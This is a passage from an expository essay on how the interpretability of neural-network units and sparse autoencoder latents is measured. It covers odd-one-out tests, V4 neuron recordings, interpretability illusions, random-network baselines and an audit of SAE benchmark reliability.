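An equal-weight average can also hide the scores of the latents that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures a latent's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and for over 30% in some SAEs. The study also reports that the most dominant latents tend to be less interpretable than the rest.

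Suppose ten of 16,000 latents score 0.2 and all the others score 0.9. The plain average still rounds to 0.90. The average weighted by activation is 0.85 if the ten account for 7.8% of total activation, and 0.69 if they account for 30%. The weighted average is more relevant to someone who wants to explain what the network does on a typical input.

Klindt and colleagues also acknowledge limits in the first two steps. The linearity result assumes as many neurons as features, whereas superposition involves more features than neurons. They also cite a proof that SAEs fail to recover sparse features optimally because the encoder is too simple. An SAE's average score will therefore probably fall short of the true features' average, even when the activations contain enough information to recover those features.

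### Why similarity depends on context

If the similarity of two inputs were a fixed number, one could define interpretability without running any trials. Let $d_h(x_i, x_j)$ be how different two inputs look to people, and let $d_f(x_i, x_j) = |f(x_i) - f(x_j)|$ be the difference in a unit's activation. Klindt and colleagues consider defining the most interpretable unit as the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \left| d_h(x_i, x_j) - d_f(x_i, x_j) \right| .$$

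They reject this definition because $d_h$ depends on context, as their example of *apple, orange, android* shows. Fixed distances cannot put apple closer to orange when the theme is fruit and closer to android when the theme is operating systems.

In an odd-one-out test, a judge that uses fixed distances between words must fail one of two good units. Suppose apple and orange are 0.3 apart, apple and android 0.5, and orange and android 0.8. The judge always picks android as the odd one out because it is farthest from the other two on average. This is correct for a unit that responds to fruit, whose top inputs are apple and orange, but wrong for one that responds to operating systems, whose top inputs are apple and android.

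Adding more top inputs can solve this even if the judge ignores context. If the second trial also includes *windows* and *linux*, all four operating systems are 0.5 from each other, and *orange* is 0.8 from every one except *apple*, then *orange* has a mean distance of 0.68, compared with 0.58 or less for the others. The judge correctly picks *orange* because its accidental similarity to *apple* is now averaged with three larger distances. Adding inputs works only if the intended theme brings most pairs close together.

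The proposed definition also counts errors against a unit that detects one thing perfectly. A perfect detector of dogs' heads has an activation of zero for both a crane and a lampshade, although people see these as very different. The sum would count every such pair as an error, and most pairs in a dataset contain no dogs' heads. An odd-one-out test avoids this because it doesn't measure whether the inputs that leave the unit inactive resemble each other.

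### One meaning that looks like several

The opposite error occurs when a unit responds to one abstract property shared by inputs that otherwise look unrelated. Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 neuron whose top images show toy windmills and dogs. CLIP separates these images into two groups, but the neuron seems to respond to the triangular shapes in both the windmills and the dogs' ears.

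If half of the images show windmills and half show dogs, a judge who compares whole objects would give this neuron the same 0.75 as the cat-and-car unit. If the property occurred in ten kinds of object, the score would fall to 0.29. A unit that mixes meanings can therefore score higher than a true feature, if the feature is abstract enough. This contradicts the assumption that all true features are maximally interpretable, at least for that judge.

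To tell the two cases apart, Dreyer and colleagues look at how the neuron computes its response. For each top image, they estimate how much every neuron $i$ in the previous layer contributed to the activation $A_k$ of neuron $k$,

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i} ,$$

which is the earlier neuron's activation times the effect of a small change in it. They assume that each meaning reaches the neuron through its own set of earlier neurons. If so, images with different meanings have different contributions, and the images of a neuron with one abstract meaning have similar ones. For the windmills and dogs, the contributions did not separate the two kinds of object.

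This is reasonable but inconclusive evidence for a shared shape. The triangle interpretation is a human guess from the pictures. Grouping by contributions also went wrong for some neurons. When many top images belonged to the same object class, their contributions could be so similar that they formed a separate group, whatever the neuron was responding to. A more direct test would measure the neuron's response to triangles on objects other than windmills and dogs, much as one can test a supposed sleekness neuron with snakes and ferrets.

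Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate inputs that look different or inputs that differ in meaning for the network. The odd-one-out score depends on how the inputs look to the judge. A low score shows that the judge sees no common theme, which matters to anyone who has to understand the unit from examples, but the network may still treat the inputs as the same thing.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

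Mixed selectivity in the brain can involve more than visual features. A neuron's firing may depend, for example, on both the object an animal sees and the task it is performing. In the simplest case, these effects add up, producing the same mixtures as in the theory of Klindt and colleagues. A neuron can also respond only to a particular combination of features. Its top inputs would then all contain that combination, so it could get a high odd-one-out score even though its firing depends on several features.

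The idea is part of a long debate about whether single neurons or whole populations represent features. Klindt and colleagues cite evidence for both, but say population codes seem common in the control of movement and rarer in visual areas. They had earlier found that the images producing the strongest responses were more similar to each other for combinations of recorded responses than for single neurons, which suggests that visual areas contain mixtures too. But that comparison did not include images that produced weaker responses.

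### Visual neurons with two informative ends

A visual neuron's strong responses may show only part of what it represents. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in V4, an area of the macaque visual cortex involved in processing texture, shape and colour. They found that many of these neurons have both preferred images, which raise their firing rate, and "anti-preferred" images, which lower it below its resting level.

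The first analysis measured the skewness of each neuron's responses to natural images, which is how lopsided their distribution is. A unit that responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few has high skewness, and one with extremes in both directions has a skewness near zero. The median skewness was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50, and 4.43 for units in a late layer. Low skewness is only weak evidence for two meaningful extremes, because any symmetrical distribution has it, including a bell curve.

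The recordings are more convincing. Gondur and colleagues trained a small network to imitate each neuron, ran about 500,000 photographs through it, and selected those with the highest predicted responses (preferred) and the lowest (anti-preferred). In the next recording session, they showed the monkeys these images mixed with random photographs. For the typical neuron, the preferred images produced a response at the 98.5th percentile of responses to random photographs, and the anti-preferred images at about the 5th. The anti-preferred images also produced weaker responses than a blank grey screen, so they were suppressing the neurons. Many of the anti-preferred images contained features as vivid as those of the preferred images.

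An odd-one-out test of top inputs would miss a feature that lowers a neuron's firing rate. Suppose the rate is the neuron's resting rate plus the strength of feature $A$ minus the strength of feature $B$. The neuron's top images all contain $A$ and lack $B$, so it can score 1 even though it is, in the terms of Klindt and colleagues, a mixture with one negative weight. A second neuron with the same $A$ and a different $B$ would have similar top images and probably get the same interpretation. Such pairs may be common, because Gondur and colleagues found that little can be inferred about a neuron's anti-preferred feature from its preferred one.

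Their human experiment tested whether people need to see both preferred and anti-preferred images to predict a unit's responses. Participants first saw preferred images, anti-preferred images, both or neither. They then chose which of two images produced the larger response, and learned the right answer after each trial. The responses came from ten ResNet-50 units and from the imitation networks for ten V4 neurons, because the neurons' real responses were too noisy for people to predict.

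For the V4 neurons, people did best when they saw both kinds of image, and did about as well with either kind alone as with no images. For the ResNet-50 units, preferred images alone worked as well as both kinds together. Top inputs may therefore give a human observer an adequate summary of many artificial units but a poor one of V4 neurons. The experiment tested only ten of each, too few to show how widely this holds.

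The difference probably comes partly from the step in networks such as ResNet-50 that replaces negative values with zero. After this step, inputs that would have suppressed a unit produce the same activation as irrelevant ones. Even before it, the low end of ResNet-50's units seems to contain less information. When Gondur and colleagues kept only the preferred ends of a set of imitated V4 neurons, they needed 2.5 times as many neurons to match the original set's object-recognition accuracy. For ResNet-50 units, they needed 1.6 times as many.

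Choosing by elimination in a two-choice test is less of a flaw for V4 neurons, because the lowest-ranked images have a meaning of their own and recognising them is part of understanding the neuron.

Researchers could adapt the odd-one-out test by running it once with the images that activate a neuron most and once with those that activate it least, taking the intruders from the middle of the range both times. Intruders from the opposite end would be a poor choice because they may share a theme that a judge could learn to spot over repeated trials. Separate scores would show whether each end is coherent, whereas a single average of 0.6 could mean that the judge is always right at one end and only guessing at the other.

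Gondur and colleagues caution that they recorded only about 200 of the millions of neurons in V4, and that some electrodes probably picked up several neurons at once. The preferred and anti-preferred features of one "neuron" might therefore belong to different cells. The recordings also came from only two monkeys. However, the recordings they reanalysed from V1 and inferior temporal cortex had median skewness of 1.17 and 0.69, so suppression by specific images may not be confined to V4.

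## What coherent top examples do not establish

Like those of V4 neurons, the top examples of artificial units can mislead. The first problem with them is the collection of inputs they come from.

### One neuron in several text collections

In 2021, researchers studying BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reported that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest different meanings in different text collections. Someone who looked at only one collection could conclude that the neuron represents one simple concept when it actually represents something far more complex. The researchers called this an "interpretability illusion" and also found it in directions that combine several neurons.

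They traced the illusion partly to the collections, which each cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Encyclopaedia articles, for example, contain few questions, so a neuron's top sentences there would rarely show how it responds to questions. They also traced it to the geometry of BERT's representations. If a model places similar sentences close together, the sentences farthest along some direction may all be neighbours, and so look alike even if the direction has no meaning of its own.

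The same thing can happen in an odd-one-out test. Suppose a unit responds equally to recipes and contracts. Its top inputs are all recipes in text from cookery websites and all contracts in court records. The unit scores 1 on both collections, and neither result shows that it also responds to the other kind of text. On a collection with equal numbers of recipes and contracts, it would score 0.75 with the judge from the cat-and-car example.

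One way to check for this is to mix the collections within a trial. The judge could see three top texts from the cookery websites, one top text from the court records and, as the intruder, a court record that doesn't activate the unit. Both court records differ from the recipes in style, so the judge can't identify the intruder by style alone. If the unit had the same meaning in both collections, the judge should still find the intruder. But the contract that activates this unit has no more in common with the recipes than the intruder does, so the judge can only guess between the two court records.

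The BERT result is five years old and concerns neurons, but van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of text collection also matters for SAE latents.

### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score meant to detect learned features should be clearly lower for it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

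They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three kinds of random copy. One was the model before its first training step. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Only one of these two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They also ran a control that ought to fail, in which they took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred.

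Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activation values, with 32 latents active at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent, then used that explanation to judge highlighted texts in the fuzzing task. Heap and colleagues measured success by AUC.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped, while the control stayed near the chance level of 0.5. The random copies of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained networks, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in 2023 in transformers with only one layer. But the overlap appears in the larger models, which are closer to the ones researchers most want to understand. It also persisted when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

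These scores rest on written explanations, and Heap and colleagues did not run an intruder test. There is still good reason to expect a similar result from one, because fuzzing agreed well with human intruder scores in Paulo and Belrose's study. Many of the latents from random networks also seem to respond to only one or a few tokens, and an intruder is very easy to spot among four passages with the same word highlighted, whatever the network has learned.

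Heap and colleagues measured this narrowness by the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

Entropy is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random copies, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. Entropy therefore distinguished the trained models from the random copies where the interpretability scores had not. But it can't replace those scores, because the control had high entropy throughout even though its latents were close to meaningless.

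Klindt and colleagues ran a control on an untrained network, using image similarity rather than explanations. K-means directions already had an advantage over neurons before training, but the kind of similarity changed with training. In the simulated two-choice test, average colour was a good guide to the untrained network's units, while class labels were a better guide to the trained network's units.

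Their result is narrower than that of Heap and colleagues. It comes from a single vision network and shows only that the gap between directions and neurons does not depend on training. Trained and untrained units may still differ in coherence. But in both studies, training changed what the top examples had in common. A judge that accepts any resemblance would score four blue pictures as highly as four pictures of ships.

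### How random features can look coherent

One reply to these results is that the structure comes from the data. Suppose each input is a mixture of a few features from a long list, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ records how strongly each feature is present, the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A layer that multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$ produces

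$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

Only the feature directions have changed, from $D$ to $WD$. The list $z$ is the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. A random network can therefore pass on features of its input that it did not learn.

The argument is exact only for linear layers. To illustrate the nonlinear case, Heap and colleagues packed three rarely active features into two dimensions and passed the data through a small random network. The features were still visible as separate arms in a plot of the output. In another experiment, ordinary word embeddings became easier to rebuild from a few latents after passing through a random network. Random networks may therefore add some sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

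The control favours the data explanation. The control network, which had trained weights but no consistent vector for each token, scored near chance. In the largest model, the random copies scored about as well as the trained network, even though they had only consistent vectors and no trained weights. For this kind of score, consistent inputs apparently mattered more than anything the network had learned.

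The same reasoning applies to images. A random filter that happens to give blue a large positive weight will respond most to pictures of sea and sky. An odd-one-out judge would be right to call these pictures similar. Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE might faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. But the similarity of the pictures would not show that the network had learned to detect the sea.

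A copy of the network with random weights provides a baseline for coherence. If latents from the trained network average 0.80 on the odd-one-out test and latents from the random copy average 0.78, almost all of the coherence could come from the data. A stricter test, such as the comparison with known biological concepts in *InterPLM*, can sometimes distinguish the trained network's latents from the random copy's.

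Individual SAE latents in a trained network may represent learned and quite abstract features even when the average score is no higher than for a random network. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Even if the network has learned a feature, the top examples don't show how closely a unit's activation tracks it. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 photographs in a collection show dogs' heads, and the 100 photographs that most activate each of three units all show dogs' heads. With random intruders, each unit should get an odd-one-out score of about 1. A unit's sensitivity is the share of the 1,000 dog photographs that activate it, and its specificity is the share of the other 49,000 photographs that leave it inactive.

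| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs' heads that activate it | 1,000 | 100 | 600 |
| Other photographs that activate it | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Share of activating photographs that show dogs' heads | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Correlation between activity and dogs' heads | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Only unit A is a dog's-head detector in the full sense. Unit B does not activate for 90% of dogs' heads. Unit C has a specificity of 0.97, but 70% of the photographs that activate it show something else. When a property is rare, specificity can be high even if most of the activating photographs lack the property, because so many photographs lack it overall. The share of activating photographs that have the property is more informative.

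Sampling from the whole range of activations, as Paulo and Belrose do with their deciles, would reveal the problem with unit C. If the 1,400 other photographs are unrelated to each other, and each trial uses four random activating photographs, the judge from the cat-and-car example would score 0.26. Unit B would still score 1, because the dogs' heads that don't activate it never appear in a trial.

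To measure sensitivity, a researcher has to start from the property and see how often the unit responds to it. This normally requires naming the property, which odd-one-out tests were meant to avoid. A similarity model could partly remove this need. The researcher could use it to find the photographs that most resemble the unit's top images, then count how many activate the unit. Most would not activate unit B. But a low count could also mean that the unit responds to something more specific than the similarity model can detect.

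### Scoring descriptions over all inputs

If a unit has a name or description, one can test it on the whole dataset by correlating the presence of the described concept with the unit's activation. This takes many human judgements because most randomly chosen photographs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. In 2026, researchers reduced the number needed for vision neurons by favouring photographs that strongly activated the neuron and in which a vision-language model detected the concept, then correcting the estimate for this uneven sampling. For concepts that the model could detect almost perfectly, the average error with 180 photographs per neuron fell from 68% to 9%.

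Three Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether the concept was present in each photograph. Testing one description cost about $2.20. The researchers compared five automatic methods of describing neurons, using 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. The best method's one-concept descriptions had average correlations of 0.18 and 0.25 with the neurons' activations. These figures combine the workers' answers with the vision-language model's estimates. The workers' answers alone gave 0.13 and 0.10.

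Even a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Descriptions that combined several concepts reached 0.38 and 0.35, though the model alone judged whether those concepts were present. In the nine-network study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people were right in 83% of two-choice trials on ResNet-50, where every image came from an extreme of a unit's activation range. The two studies used different neurons and tasks, so their figures can't be converted into each other. But they suggest that people can often recognise a neuron's extremes even when a short description predicts little of its overall behaviour.

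A low correlation may also reflect a poor description, since a better one might exist that no method found. The researchers expect top examples to be a better guide to SAE latents than to neurons, because latents tend to have fewer meanings, but they did not test this. Their workers were not experts, which may have favoured simple descriptions over ones that require specialised knowledge.

### An audit of SAE benchmarks

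Scores for whole SAEs need their own checks, because researchers use them to decide which training method is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for SAEs on language models. None is an odd-one-out score, and the closest, autointerp, scores written explanations.

The first check scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise. The second used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. A good benchmark should give higher scores to SAEs with a better match. The third check followed four deliberately different SAEs through training on activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. It compared the differences in score between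 the SAEs with how much each one's score fluctuated between checkpoints.

| Measure | What it tests | Noise between repeats | Correlation with true quality | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents predict a known attribute | 0.3–1.2% | 0.49 to 0.87 | 1.8–4.2 |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.2% | – | 5–7 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | Whether changing latents alters one attribute and leaves others alone | 0.2% | – | 2.6 |
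| Autointerp | Whether explanations predict activation | 0.5% | – | 1.8 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting latents removes a classifier's bias | 3–7% | −0.64 to 0.65 | 1.5–3.9 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting latents harms only the intended classifier | 3–39% | about 0 at the usual setting | 1.1–3.9 |

The ranges cover different settings of the same measure. Chanin advises against using the last two. At some settings, scores on both fell as an SAE trained longer. A perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, also ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal.

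Autointerp was fairly stable, averaging 0.839 on the main SAE with a standard deviation of 0.004. If two SAEs are scored once each, a difference of less than about 0.016 means little. But autointerp's signal-to-noise ratio was low, at 1.8, even when comparing SAEs of different designs. Chanin compares choosing a winner from a single checkpoint at such ratios to a coin flip. A harder comparison used four variants of one design, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and autointerp was not among them.

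Chanin also replaced a trained SAE's weights with random ones, and its autointerp score fell from 0.790 to 0.694. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks, whereas Chanin put a random SAE on a trained network, so their results need not contradict each other. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a much smaller gap between trained SAEs and its own random baselines, so the result also depends on what the researcher randomises.

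In another version, Chanin kept the trained latents but shuffled the directions that the SAE uses to rebuild the network's activations. Each latent was active on the same texts as before but now contributed the wrong direction, which ruins the reconstruction. The autointerp score stayed at exactly 0.790. An odd-one-out score would not change either, because it also depends only on which inputs activate a latent. Coherent examples therefore provide no evidence about whether a latent's direction is right.

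### Odd-one-out scores under the same checks

Odd-one-out scores have so far only partly passed these checks. It is still unknown how much intruder detection scores vary when new texts are drawn.

Jedryszek and Crook's judge was highly accurate on latents known to respond to a single amino acid, and this is the closest thing to a ground-truth check. It shows that the method works in easy cases, but not that it ranks less clear-cut latents correctly.

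Word intrusion has distinguished very different representations, such as SPINE's dimensions and those of ordinary word embeddings. It is less reliable when the differences are small, as Hoyle and colleagues found when one topic model did better on word intrusion and another did better on direct ratings.

Measuring the noise in a comparison of SAEs is straightforward in principle. Suppose a researcher scores $M$ randomly chosen latents from an SAE with $n$ trials each. If the latents' true scores have mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the standard error of the SAE's average is

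$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\bar s(1-\bar s) - \tau^2}{n}\right)} .$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the choice of latents and the second from the limited number of trials. With $\bar s = 0.65$, $\tau = 0.25$ and 20 trials, the first is about eight times as large as the second. Two SAEs with 100 tested latents each would have to differ by about 0.07 to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level. Doubling the number of trials barely lowers this threshold, but testing 1,000 latents per SAE lowers it to about 0.02. Testing that many would cost about $100 per SAE at the price Jedryszek and Crook paid.

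Chanin's results also suggest that the choice of latents adds noise. When autointerp used the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on the main SAE but barely changed on a smaller SAE. Fixing the latents works only for repeated tests of one SAE, because a second SAE has different latents. Chanin suggests looking for selections of latents that carry over from one training run to another.

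A ground-truth check is harder to arrange. Chanin could not test autointerp on the artificial activations because they do not come from real text, so an odd-one-out judge would also have no examples to compare. A researcher could avoid this problem by using labelled photographs to construct units that respond to one label, such as "cat", and others that respond to two, three or ten unrelated labels. The odd-one-out score should fall as the number of labels rises. If a ten-label unit scored as high as a single-label one, the problem would have to lie in the judge or in how the researcher chose the images.
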